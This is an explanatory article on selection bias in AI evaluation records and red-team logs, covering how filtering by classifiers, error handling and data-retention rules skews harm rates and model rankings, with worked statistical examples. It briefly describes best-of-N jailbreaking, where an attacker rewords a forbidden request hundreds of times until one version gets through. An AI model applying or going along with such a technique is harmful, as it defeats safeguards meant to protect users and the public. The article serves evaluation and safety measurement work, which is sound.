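# Selection bias in AI evaluation transcripts and red-team logs kept only after a later stage

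## How evaluation records are produced, filtered and kept

An AI evaluation is a test in which someone gives a language model prompts or tasks and scores its responses. In a red-team exercise, which is a kind of evaluation, testers act as attackers and try to make the model produce something harmful. Both leave records. These records are transcripts, attack attempts, user conversations, and runs by agents, which are systems that let a model use tools in a loop until a task ends. Evaluators often analyse only some of them, such as the attacks that succeeded, the conversations that a classifier flagged or the runs that finished. A rate computed from this subset can differ from the rate for all attempts, conversations and runs. This error is called selection bias, whether it occurs in a single rate or in a comparison based on one.

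Suppose a company wants to know whether a new system prompt (the standing instructions that precede each conversation) makes its chatbot safer. Testers send the same 1,000 attack prompts to the chatbot under the old system prompt and under the new one. The *exposure* is the thing whose effect the evaluator is studying, which is the choice of system prompt here, but in other evaluations is which model ran or which safeguard was on. The *target quantity* is the rate or effect that the evaluator wants to know, stated together with the records it refers to. Here it is the difference between the two system prompts in the share of all 1,000 attacks that draw a harmful reply. "The share of harmful replies" is too vague to be a target quantity because it doesn't specify whether refused or crashed attempts count.

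A *post-exposure variable* is anything determined after the exposure that the exposure may have affected, such as whether the chatbot refused. A *retention rule* is the condition a record must meet at a later stage to be kept or scored, such as "a classifier flagged the reply". The rule splits the 2,000 records into kept and discarded ones. The *selection gap* is the rate among kept records minus the rate among all records.

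### From prompt to score

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) defines a log as any record produced by using an AI system, including prompts, replies, reasoning, tool call results, timestamps, error codes and earlier scores. An archive may not hold all of these for every attempt, and losses can start before the model under test receives a prompt. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets. One had removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, because the labels did not match the practitioner's own understanding of copyright violation. Another had searched existing conversations for adversarial prompts, then kept only those whose replies were flagged as harmful by Llama Guard, a safety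 classifier.

Once the model is running, the error handler can drop a record. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), by default aborts an evaluation at the first error. An evaluator can choose to tolerate errors instead, for example in up to 10% of samples (a sample is one task attempt). According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, the failed samples then normally get no score. UK AISI also warns that automatic retries can shift the results. If a bug in the agent occurs only on certain inputs, those inputs get extra attempts and may succeed more often than the rest. When an agent refuses, the scorer by default grades whatever the agent produced, and the sample stays in. Another setting treats a refusal as an error, which can remove the sample from the score.

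The samples then go to a grader, which may be a string match, a set of unit tests or another language model. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* describes a run of four samples: one correct answer, one wrong answer, one scoring error, and one case where the grading model returned nothing readable. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5 because it counts only the correct and wrong answers in the denominator. If the errored sample had instead crashed during the task, the evaluator could have told Inspect to score whatever the agent had reached by then, and a wrong partial result would have lowered the accuracy to one in three. Both figures are correct, but they are calculated from different sets of records. Inspect also stores the number of scored and unscored samples, so anyone who opens the log can see that the 0.5 is based on only two samples.

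Quality screening comes next. Dubois and colleagues list removing incomplete runs as an ordinary step in preparing logs, and their example code keeps only transcripts whose status is "complete". They also checked that each pairing of model and evaluation had the same number of samples, which would reveal whether one model had lost more runs than the others. In their view, whether to exclude damaged logs, fill in the missing values or carry on with incomplete data depends on the goals of the analysis.

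A much larger screen appears in Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, who collected 345,667 agent trajectories (step-by-step records of a run) from 21 benchmarks and ended with 27,803. They logged every discard with its reason, which makes the screen unusually easy to inspect:

| Reason for removal | Trajectories removed |
|---|---|
| Model outside the study's list | 63,485 |
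| Result stored, but no trajectory | 18,294 |
| Fewer than five events | 21,181 |
| Fewer than five steps that could be annotated | 21,820 |
| Sampling, at most 30 per combination of model, task and harness | 151,944 |
| Other reasons, combined | 41,140 |

The cap of 30 removes the most runs but is probably the least worrying filter, because its effect on a run's *inclusion probability*, the chance that the run ends up in the sample, is easy to calculate. In a group of 300, that chance is about one in ten. The sample also balances successes against failures where outcomes exist, so it should not be used to estimate success rates. Excluding the 43,001 short runs is probably more worrying, because the length of a run depends partly on the model. When an agent gives up or finishes after three steps, that run is missing from the model's behavioural profile.

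### People, reports and storage

Few projects can have people read every record. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had run a competition with more than 2 million interactions and thought it infeasible even to hire people to look at them all. Projects therefore often use a classifier to select what human reviewers see. If reviewers see only the records it flags, they cannot catch what it misses, so Dubois and colleagues advise sampling and reviewing unflagged records too.

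Human testers also filter records, sometimes before any software does. If a red-teamer tries forty wordings in a scratch window and submits only the one that worked, the record omits the thirty-nine failures.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that most agent benchmarks publish only pass or fail results. From these alone, a reader cannot tell whether an agent understood a bug or copied the patch from the project's version history. Some leaderboards, including SWE-Bench and Terminal-Bench, have begun to release logs alongside the scores.

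Storage is the last stage, where a deletion schedule determines which records are removed. For consumer plans from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the schedule in *How long do you store my data?* depends largely on whether an automated system flagged the chat. If Anthropic's trust and safety systems flag a chat as a violation of the usage policy, the company keeps the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. When a user deletes a chat, it is removed from the chat history immediately and from back-end storage within 30 days. If users allow training on their chats, Anthropic may keep a further, de-identified copy for up to five years. It keeps the data attached to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for five years. Chats that nobody flags, rates or deletes have no fixed term and are kept only "as long as reasonably necessary". Anthropic also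 reserves the right to keep any chat where the law, a dispute or enforcement of the usage policy requires it.

An analyst at the company might open this archive eighteen months after a model's release to estimate how often the model gave dangerous advice. The flagged chats may all still be there, but an unknown share of the unflagged ones will be gone. The missing chats are unlikely to be a random sample, since people who asked for something illegal or embarrassing have more reason to delete a chat than people who asked for a recipe. Any dangerous replies that the classifier missed were among the unflagged chats. By the third year, the text of the flagged chats may also be gone, leaving only their scores.

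Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* describes different terms for business customers. The company deletes API data within 30 days, with exceptions, and applies the same two-year and seven-year limits to flagged chats. It does not keep prompts or outputs from organisations that have a zero data retention agreement.

On 9 June 2026, zero retention stopped being the default for such organisations when they use the most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period for prompts and outputs of "Mythos-class" models on every platform that offers them. Anthropic then deletes the data automatically unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Retention on consumer plans has not changed. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes the 30 days as a minimum. It lists Claude Mythos 5, 5.1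 and 5.2 and the corresponding Fable versions, which run on the same underlying models with extra safeguards.

Anthropic says it made the change because some attacks show up only when someone looks at many requests together. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker rewords the same forbidden request hundreds of times until one version gets through, and an archive that kept only the successful version would hide the pattern. Anthropic holds both flagged and unflagged traffic for thirty days, so a *random audit*, a review of records drawn by chance from those that the retention rule would discard, is at least technically possible. It is less clear whether anyone may carry one out, because Anthropic permits human review only through a controlled access path, and the example it gives is flagged content.

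This arrangement is changing. Eligible businesses can use the Fable models with zero retention until the system described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* is available. Under that system, the customer can store the monitoring data in its own cloud account and receives the flags directly. OpenAI is testing a system in which it would keep no customer data and receive only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Researchers would then have no single archive from which to calculate a misuse rate across all customers.

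### Three kinds of loss

Sometimes the content of a discarded record is gone but a count or score remains. Examples include the 18,294 results without trajectories in Zhao and colleagues' collection and the safety scores kept after a flagged chat is deleted. Evaluators using Inspect can also do this deliberately, with an option in UK AISI's *inspect eval-retry* that leaves samples out of the log file. They still know how many such records there were, and perhaps how they scored, but cannot grade them again or use them to answer new questions.

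In other cases the record exists but nobody has labelled it. No human has read most of the 2 million competition chats, and a sample with an unreadable grader verdict stays in the log without a usable score. This loss is the easiest to repair because someone can label at least a random portion later.

The worst case is a record that leaves no trace, so that the total number of records is unknown. Statisticians call such data truncated. The red-teamer's thirty-nine unsubmitted attempts are an example, as are deleted user chats if nobody kept a tally. When software fails, evaluators can often still work out which records are missing. LangChain, which makes tools for building and testing applications on language models, documents a setting that keeps errored runs out of the log, but an evaluator who still has the dataset can list the examples that never succeeded. After a crash, Inspect holds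 unsaved samples in a temporary database for only three days, but its log ordinarily records which samples were due to run, so an evaluator can still count the missing ones.

### Confounding, judge error and noise

*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes two ways epidemiologists have used the term "selection bias". In descriptive work, it traditionally meant that a sample does not represent its population. In causal work, it means more specifically that the exposure and the outcome, or variables correlated with them, both affect whether a record is in the sample. Presence in the sample is then a *collider*, a variable with two or more causes, and restricting the analysis to one of its values can create an association between those causes. AI evaluators face the descriptive problem when they report a rate and the causal problem when they compare models.

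Confounding comes from a common cause of exposure and outcome. For example, if experienced attackers prefer to test one particular model, that model will look weak because of who tested it. *A structural approach to selection bias* (2004) classifies bias as selection bias when it comes from restricting the analysis to a common effect. Such bias can arise even when the evaluator assigned prompts to models at random.

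A judge error is a wrong result for a record that is still in the analysis. For example, Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug on the HCAST task suite led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Perfect grading would fix judge errors but not selection bias, because discarded records are left out of the calculation regardless of their grade.

Collecting more records reduces small-sample noise but does not tend to reduce selection bias. Ten times as many flagged chats give a more precise estimate of the rate among flagged chats, which may still differ from the rate among all chats.

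### Filters before and after the exposure

One practitioner removed HarmBench's 100 copyright prompts, a set that was fixed before any model answered them. Every model tested afterwards gets the same remaining prompts, so comparisons between models are fair on those prompts but don't cover copyright. This kind of filter changes the population of prompts that the result describes, and stating the new population is usually enough to avoid misleading readers.

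Filtering on a post-exposure variable, such as whether a run finished, can also distort the comparison between models. Suppose two models both solve the 50 easy tasks in a set and fail the 50 hard ones, but one times out on 40 of the hard tasks. If the evaluator drops unfinished runs, that model scores 50 out of 60 and the other scores 50 out of 100, although they solved the same tasks. The scores differ because the models are now graded on different mixes of tasks, and the models' own behavior caused that difference. Limiting the claim to finished runs does not fix the problem. *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias* notes that an effect estimated from a selected sample may be wrong even for that sample.

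It can be hard to tell whether a filter falls before or after the exposure, because the answer can depend on which model is being tested. The practitioner described earlier kept prompts whose replies Llama Guard had judged harmful. That list is fixed before a new model is tested, but it consists of failures by the chatbot that wrote the replies, so using it to compare the two would be biased against that chatbot.

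Correcting a flawed benchmark raises a similar doubt. Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a simulated customer-service test. After they excluded those tasks, the average share of tasks that agents solved on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The flaws existed before any agent attempted the tasks, but the researchers developed their criteria by looking at tasks that nearly every agent failed, which made the search more likely to find flaws that lower scores than flaws that raise them. They limited this problem by withholding the pass or fail results from the judging models and checking each task by hand, but some of the rise may still come from starting with tasks that nearly every agent failed.

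Even a filter applied at the outset can bias results when the evaluator does not control the exposure. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* gives the example of a study of exercise and heart health among adults who visit community health centres. Health-conscious people are more likely to exercise and to take part, while people of higher socioeconomic status are more likely to take part and to have healthy hearts. Studying only participants therefore distorts the relation between exercise and heart health. An evaluator who runs every prompt through every model avoids this bias, because nothing about a prompt influences which model receives it. The bias can still affect logs of ordinary use, where users choose their own models.

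## How far a rate among kept records can be from the true rate

Suppose testers send 10,000 attacks to each of two chatbots, Model X and Model Y. Model X gives 1,000 harmful replies and Model Y gives 500, so Model Y is safer. A classifier then screens all the replies, and the archive keeps only those it flags. The classifier flags 80% of the harmful replies from each model, but it also flags 20% of Model X's harmless replies and 5% of Model Y's. Reviewers later label every archived reply correctly.

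| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful replies | 1,000 | 500 |
| True harm rate | 10% | 5% |
| Harmful replies kept | 800 | 400 |
| Harmless replies kept | 1,800 | 475 |
| All replies kept | 2,600 | 875 |
| Harm rate in the archive | 30.8% | 45.7% |

The reviewers made no mistakes, and the classifier was equally good at catching harm in both models, but anyone who sees only the archive will think Model Y is more dangerous.

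### The selection gap as a covariance

A short formula gives the size of the error. Let Y be 1 if a reply is harmful and 0 if it is not (this Y has nothing to do with the name of Model Y). Let S be 1 if the archive kept the reply and 0 if it did not. E stands for an average over all records, so E(Y) is the true harm rate and E(S), or P(S = 1), is the share kept. The harm rate among kept records is the share of all records that are both harmful and kept, divided by the share kept. Subtracting the true rate gives the selection gap:

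gap = E(YS) / E(S) − E(Y)

gap = (E(YS) − E(Y) × E(S)) / E(S)

gap = Cov(Y, S) / P(S = 1)

The last line uses the definition of covariance, the average of a product minus the product of the averages. For Model X, 10% of all replies are harmful, 26% are kept, and 8% are both. The covariance is 0.08 − 0.10 × 0.26 = 0.054. Dividing by 0.26 gives 0.208, or 20.8 percentage points, which is the difference between the harmful rate among kept replies (30.8%) and the rate among all replies (10%).

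The identity follows from algebra alone, so it holds however the filter selects records. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) traces it to Hartley and Ross's 1954 work on ratio estimators. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) applies it to tests of models' written reasoning.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the covariance simplifies to p(1 − p)(a − b), where p is the true harm rate, a is the share of harmful replies that the filter keeps and b is the share of harmless replies it keeps. The direction of the gap therefore depends only on how a compares with b. Both archives above have an upward gap because the classifier selects a larger share of harmful replies than of harmless ones. The gap could be downward if users delete their most embarrassing chats or a company purges dangerous text. If an archive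 of Model X kept 20% of the harmful replies and 80% of the harmless ones, it would hold 200 harmful replies out of 7,400, a rate of 2.7%. If it kept 30% of each kind, it would hold 300 out of 3,000, which is the true rate of 10%.

The 2.7% archive has the same covariance as the 30.8% archive, but with the opposite sign. Its error is only 7.3 points because the covariance is divided by the share of records kept, which is 74% rather than 26%. The same division explains Model Y's large gap. Its covariance is smaller than Model X's (0.036 against 0.054), but its archive keeps under 9% of the replies, so the gap is 40.7 points.

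Whether a small archive is a problem depends on how it became small. If the company deleted a random half of Model X's archive, the covariance and the share kept would both fall by about half, so the rate would stay close to 30.8%.

The identity also gives the error in the average of an outcome with more than two values, such as a severity score from 0 to 10. A gap of zero is less reassuring for such scores, because an archive that keeps the replies scored 0 or 10 and drops those in between might get the average right and still greatly overstate the share of 10s. For this reason, Meng treats data quality as relative to a particular analysis.

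### How the order of two models flips

The reversal is easier to follow in odds. A 10% harm rate means odds of 1 to 9, or one harmful reply for every nine harmless ones. The filter multiplies these odds by a/b, the retention rate for harmful replies divided by the rate for harmless ones. For Model X the ratio is 80/20 = 4, which turns 1 to 9 into 4 to 9. For Model Y it is 80/5 = 16, which turns 1 to 19 into 16 to 19.

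*A Framework for Understanding Selection Bias in Real-World Healthcare Data* (Kundu, Morrison and colleagues, 2023) derives the same relation for hospital databases, where people with a disease may be more likely to be included than people without it. Selection adds log(a/b) to the true log odds. If this term is the same for every group of patients, it shifts the baseline but leaves comparisons of odds between groups intact. Those comparisons also become biased if the term varies with the factor being studied.

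Suppose the classifier had flagged 20% of harmless replies from both models. The harm rate would then be 30.8% in Model X's archive and 17.4% in Model Y's. The order would be right, but the difference would be 13 points instead of the true 5. Model X's true odds of harm are about 2.1 times Model Y's, so the order reverses once Model Y's retention ratio is more than 2.1 times Model X's. If the other rates stay the same, this happens when the classifier flags fewer than about 9.5% of Model Y's harmless replies.

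The classifier is equally sensitive to harm from both models, but it recognises Model Y's harmless replies more reliably. Fewer of them enter the archive to dilute the harmful ones, so Model Y looks worse. In the same way, reducing a classifier's false alarms will raise the harm rate in the archive even if the chatbot has not changed. If the evaluator knows that each model faced 10,000 attacks, dividing the number of harmful replies in the archive by 10,000 gives 8% for Model X and 4% for Model Y. Both figures are too low, but they are in the right order.

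Real classifiers make errors of this size. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) measures how models respond to prompts designed to get around their safeguards. Its ensemble of automated evaluators missed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The benchmark uses the ensemble to score responses, not to discard them, but if someone used it to decide which of Model X's responses to keep, 19.7% of the kept responses would be harmful. That is closer to the true rate than 30.8%, but only because the ensemble raises more false alarms.

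Rankings depend more on whether such errors differ between models. The benchmark's developers compare each system with a fixed reference, which should cancel some of the error that all systems share, but they warn that the rest may remain. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) explains that a judge can make equally safe systems appear different if its error rates differ between them. It cites evidence that hallucinated content in replies can trigger false alarms in commonly used judges, so a model that hallucinates more under attack could end up in Model X's position. It also criticises jailbreak studies for rarely reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each target model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) is an exception. It gives preliminary false-positive and false-negative rates for every model, but these are based on 600 human-labelled responses spread across all the models.

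### Why more records of the same kind do not help

If the testers sent Model X a million attacks and the classifier behaved as before, the archive would grow to 260,000 replies, and 30.8% of them would still be harmful. That rate would remain 20.8 points too high, because neither the covariance nor the share kept would change, but the usual 95% margin of error would shrink from about 1.8 points to 0.2 points.

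Meng studied this problem after an agency asked whether to trust a 5% survey sample more than an administrative dataset covering 80% of the population. The answer starts from the same identity, split into three factors:

gap = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of records kept, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how much the outcome varies across records. ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation between the outcome and whether a record was kept. For Model X the three factors are 0.41, 1.69 and 0.3, and their product is again 0.208.

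Even choosing records by lottery produces a small correlation by chance. Its typical size is 1/√(N − 1), where N is the number of records before filtering, so it shrinks as N grows and is about 0.01 for 10,000 attacks. If the filter depends on the content of the replies, the correlation can stay at 0.41 however many attacks there are. The rate in Model X's archive is therefore about 41 times further from the true rate than the rate among 2,600 randomly chosen replies would typically be. With a million attacks and the same correlation, it would be about 410 times further off than the rate in a random sample of the same size. This ratio grows with the square root of N, which Meng calls the Law of Large Populations. Meng calls the resulting overconfidence, which grows with the size of the dataset, the Big Data Paradox.

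Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, the number of randomly drawn records that would be about as accurate. This is two for Model X's 2,600 kept replies and less than one for Model Y's 875. Estimating Model Y's harm rate as 0% or 100% from a single randomly drawn attack would give a smaller root-mean-square error than using the archive. The effective sample size more familiar in survey work adjusts only for uneven weights. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that it leaves out any remaining selection bias, so it cannot be used to detect the problem here.

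These figures are extreme because the filter in the example selects for harm. Much weaker selection also makes a sample far less accurate when the population is large. Meng imagines pooling polls that reached 1% of eligible US voters in 2016, about 2.3 million people. If the electorate is evenly split, and 0.95% of Trump's supporters respond compared with 1.05% of everyone else, the correlation between supporting Trump and responding is only −0.005. But the pooled polls put Trump's support at 47.5%, and a random sample of 400 people would be as accurate. Meng chose the size of this bias to match an estimate from a large survey of that election.

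Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the analysis for 2024 with a survey of 60,000 people. After adjustment for turnout, the correlation for Trump voters was −0.0030. Before weighting, the 4,222 respondents in Texas were about as informative as 19 random ones, and the 88 in Wyoming about as informative as 17, so having 48 times as many respondents made almost no difference.

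Selection in surveys can also change a ranking, as the classifier did with the two chatbots. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of COVID-19 vaccinations. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week was 17 percentage points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a random sample of addresses, was off by 4.2 points. In March, the Facebook survey's ranking of the states only weakly matched the official one, with a rank correlation of 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement. By May the correlation had risen to 0.78, although the estimated rates had become less accurate. A large error in a rate therefore doesn't show whether the ranking is also wrong.

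In *Big data, big problems* (2021), Reinhart and Tibshirani, of the Carnegie Mellon group behind the Facebook survey, objected to this use of Meng's framework. They argue that the survey served its intended purposes well, and that the data defect correlation is relevant only to estimating a population's overall rate and doesn't account for measurement error. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023), which covers the survey's global version, partly supports them. It finds the paradox in overall vaccination rates but argues that such surveys can still help show relative changes.

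Both objections apply to evaluation archives. If the reviewers had mislabelled some of Model X's replies, the rate in the archive would have changed for reasons unrelated to selection, and the identity would have combined the two errors. Meng accepts this limit and applies the identity only where the recorded values can be trusted. The point about relative changes holds only if the retention ratio a/b stays the same from month to month. In that case, an archive can show whether harm is rising even if it is useless for estimating the level of harm.

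### Missing at random and not at random

An evaluator cannot compute the data defect correlation from the archive alone, because every record in it has S = 1 and a constant S cannot be correlated with harm. To estimate the correlation, the evaluator needs to know or assume something about why the other records are missing. Statisticians sort such assumptions into three classes, following a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, define the classes by what the missingness depends on. In the example, the missing values are the harm labels of the discarded replies.

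Data are *missing completely at random* if retention is unrelated to anything about the record. If each archive had kept a random 26% of all replies, it would hold 2,600 replies, of which about 260 would be harmful for Model X and about 130 for Model Y. Apart from chance, the covariance would be zero and both rates would be correct.

*Missing at random* is a confusing name, because retention in this class is usually far from random overall. It may depend on anything the evaluator has recorded for every reply, including the discarded ones, but it is random among replies that are alike in those respects. Suppose 2,000 of the attacks on Model X asked it to play a role and produced 800 harmful replies, while the other 8,000 were direct requests and produced 200. The archive keeps a random 90% of the role-play replies and a random 10% of the direct ones. It then holds 740 harmful replies out of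 2,600, or 28.5%, which is nearly as misleading as the original 30.8%. The rates within each type are still correct, at 40% for role-play and 2.5% for direct requests. An evaluator who knows how many attacks of each type there were can therefore calculate the overall rate as 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 10%.

Everything else is *missing not at random*, including the original archive, where the classifier responds to harm itself and nobody has labelled the discarded replies for harm. Mohan and Pearl illustrate the difference with a school study of obesity. If students lose their questionnaires by accident, their weights are missing completely at random. If teenagers of certain ages refuse to report their weight out of rebellion, the weights are missing at random, because the school knows everyone's age. If obese students don't report their weight because they are embarrassed, the weights are missing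 not at random.

Data of this last kind can be consistent with very different true rates. Model X's archive holds 800 harmful and 1,800 harmless replies out of 10,000 attacks. It would hold the same counts if the model had given 4,000 harmful replies, of which the filter kept 20%, and 6,000 harmless ones, of which it kept 30%. The true harm rate would then be 40%, compared with about 31% in the archive.

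Saving the classifier's verdict on every reply does not remove this ambiguity, because the archive contains no unflagged replies and we cannot infer from the flagged ones how many of the unflagged ones were harmful. This is true even though the labels would formally be missing at random, since retention would depend only on a recorded verdict. Mohan and Pearl generally require some surviving records for every combination of the recorded variables, because otherwise the missing values could be anything. In the role-play example, the 800 direct replies in the archive meet that requirement.

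Sometimes an outside source can supply the missing information. Chooi used the average correlation from the 2016 survey to correct the 2024 survey, which reduced the typical error in Trump's state vote shares from 13 points to 5. Chooi says the method probably worked because the bias was similar in both elections. A red team that used a correlation from last year's archive would also need the classifier, the attackers and the models to have stayed similar.

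The names of the three classes are also easy to misapply. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, found that statisticians had used "missing at random" inconsistently. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) simulates all three classes for benchmark answers. It lists rate limits and safety refusals among the causes of answers missing completely at random, but it also uses safety refusals to motivate its simulation of answers missing not at random. Rate limits may well be random, but refusals fit the first class poorly because a model refuses some prompts much more often than others. A timeout could belong to any of the three classes. If a server failure caused it, the loss may be pure chance. If one recorded category of task tends to run long, an evaluator can compare records within that category. But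 if the model ran out of time because it was writing a long and dangerous answer, whether the record is kept depends on the missing label itself.

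## Comparing models when the filter depends on what is compared

A developer writes a new system prompt that tells its chatbot to explain why it refuses dangerous requests. Testers send the same 1,000 attacks under the old prompt and the new one. The same 100 attacks produce harmful replies under both prompts. But the refusals now mention poisons and explosives by name, which triggers the filter that selects replies for the archive. The filter keeps half of the harmful replies under both prompts, but it keeps 10% of the harmless replies under the old prompt and 30% under the new one.

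| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful replies | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful replies kept | 50 | 50 |
| Harmless replies kept | 90 | 270 |
| Harm rate in the archive | 35.7% | 15.6% |

The new prompt only caused more false alarms, but anyone who compared the two archives would conclude that it had cut harm by more than half.

The testers sent identical attacks under both prompts, so the two full sets of 1,000 replies are comparable. The archives of 140 and 320 replies are not, because the prompt affected which replies were kept. Statisticians call the mistake of comparing them conditioning on a post-exposure variable. The same mistake can happen without deleting any records, if the comparison is adjusted for something the exposure may have changed, such as whether the chatbot refused.

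### How a filter links unrelated things

In a causal diagram, an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Take 1,000 red-team attempts, of which 20% concern a severe topic such as nerve agents and 20% run to a long conversation. Topic and length have nothing to do with each other. The archive keeps an attempt if the topic is severe or the conversation is long, so two arrows point into the same place:

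severe topic → kept ← long conversation

That makes "kept" a collider. No arrow joins topic and length, but the archive links them anyway:

| | Long conversation | Short conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Severe topic | 40 (kept) | 160 (kept) |
| Other topic | 160 (kept) | 640 (discarded) |

Among all 1,000 attempts, 20% are long on both severe and milder topics. Among the 360 kept attempts, 20% of those on severe topics are long, compared with 100% of those on milder topics, because attempts on milder topics were kept only if they were long. A researcher who saw only the archive might conclude that attackers give up quickly on severe topics.

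The bias extends to anything that length affects. Suppose 50% of long conversations end in a harmful reply and 10% of short ones do, whatever the topic. The true harm rate is then 18% for both severe topics and the rest, but in the archive it is 18% for severe topics and 50% for the rest. Harm was not a criterion in the filter, but length affected both whether the archive kept an attempt and whether the attempt succeeded, which was enough to bias the comparison.

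Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres derive the size of this error for a simple linear model in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*. The error equals the hidden factor's effect on the outcome times the difference in that factor's average between the two kept groups. Here a long conversation raises the harm rate by 40 points, and the share of long conversations is 0.2 in one group and 1.0 in the other. The error is therefore 40 × (0.2 − 1.0) = −32 points, which is the entire difference between 18% and 50%. With other numbers, the error could have been positive or negative and of any size.

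Comparing long conversations only with long ones would fix this example if the evaluator had recorded conversation length, but a filter can also unbalance the groups on any other characteristic, including ones nobody recorded. Montgomery and colleagues imagine a school that randomly assigns students to a civics class and later compares voting among those with little interest in politics. Students who are still uninterested after the class are a more stubborn group than uninterested students who never took it. In this example, they are also likely to be poorer, and poorer students vote less. The class could therefore appear to reduce voting even if it didn't.

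In a starker example from medicine, the outcome itself affects who is in the data. UC Davis' *Chapter 8*, a set of course notes on selection bias, describes a trial of folic acid in pregnancy. Folic acid makes a live birth more likely, and a heart malformation makes it less likely. If researchers examine only live births, folic acid and malformations become associated even if the supplement has no effect on the heart.

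Some filters that act after the exposure are harmless, and *Revisiting sample selection as a threat to internal validity* (Rohde and Hazlett, 2023) gives rules for identifying them. Suppose a full disk destroys a random 90% of the new prompt's logs and none of the old prompt's. The exposure affects retention, but nothing else related to harm does, so both harm rates stay correct apart from chance. Bias generally arises when retention depends on both the exposure and something tied to the outcome. Retention usually depends on both when logs are filtered by the content of the replies, since the exposure changes the replies and their content is what the evaluator wants to measure.

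### Which records can be compared

We can sort the 1,000 attacks by whether the filter would keep the reply under each prompt. Statisticians call these groups *principal strata*. We can work out the size of each group if we assume that the filter keeps the same 50 harmful replies under both prompts, and that it would also keep under the new prompt every harmless reply it keeps under the old one.

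| Group | Old prompt | New prompt | Attacks | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always kept | Kept | Kept | 140 | 50 |
| Kept only under the old prompt | Kept | Discarded | 0 | 0 |
| Kept only under the new prompt | Discarded | Kept | 180 | 0 |
| Never kept | Discarded | Discarded | 680 | 50 |

The old archive contains the 140 attacks that are always kept. The new archive contains those 140 plus 180 others, none of which drew a harmful reply. Within the always-kept group, the harm rate is 35.7% under both prompts, which is correct because the new prompt changed nothing.

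Only the always-kept group has a graded reply under both prompts, so it is the only group for which the archives could supply a fair comparison. Usually nobody can identify which attacks belong to it. If the testers had sent each attack under just one prompt, the record would not show whether a reply in the new archive belonged to the 140 or to the 180.

Most social scientists can rarely put the same person through both versions of an experiment, but AI evaluators can send the same attack under both prompts and look up which attacks appear in both archives. However, chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the filter might keep the reply to an attack on one run and discard the reply on another. Whether a reply "would be kept" is therefore a matter of probability. The comparison also covers only 140 attacks, 14% of those the testers sent.

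Whether the evaluator should limit the comparison to the always-kept group depends on why the other records are missing. A harmful reply is still harmful after the filter discards it, so the harm rate over all 1,000 attacks remains a valid target, even though the evaluator lacks the data to calculate it. But if a model refuses to answer a maths question, there is no answer to check for accuracy. The evaluator then has to compare accuracy on questions that both models would answer, or define a score for refusals.

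### The dispute over policing records

The most developed debate about this problem concerns police records. Police departments typically record an encounter only if an officer stopped someone. Researchers have used these records to study whether officers use more force against minority civilians than against white civilians, usually by comparing the two groups among recorded stops. In 2020, two teams of social scientists and statisticians disagreed over whether that comparison can work.

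Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, argued that comparing rates of police force across racial groups in stop records is biased if officers discriminate when they choose whom to investigate. In an example with invented numbers, officers see 1,000 white and 1,000 minority civilians, and in each group 100 commit an assault and 100 jaywalk. Officers stop everyone who commits an assault, but they stop only the minority jaywalkers. They use force on 40% of the white assault suspects, 50% of the minority assault suspects and 10% of the minority jaywalkers. The records then show force in 40 of 100 stops of white civilians (40%) and in 60 of 200 stops of minority civilians (30%). The recorded rate of force is lower for minority civilians even though officers treated them worse at both stages.

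The bias arises when race affects who gets stopped and something missing from the records affects both the stop and the use of force. In the example, that missing factor is the seriousness of the behaviour, assuming the records omit it. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo emphasise the officer's suspicion or mood. In a diagram, race and suspicion both point to "stop", and suspicion also points to "force", so "stop" is again a collider.

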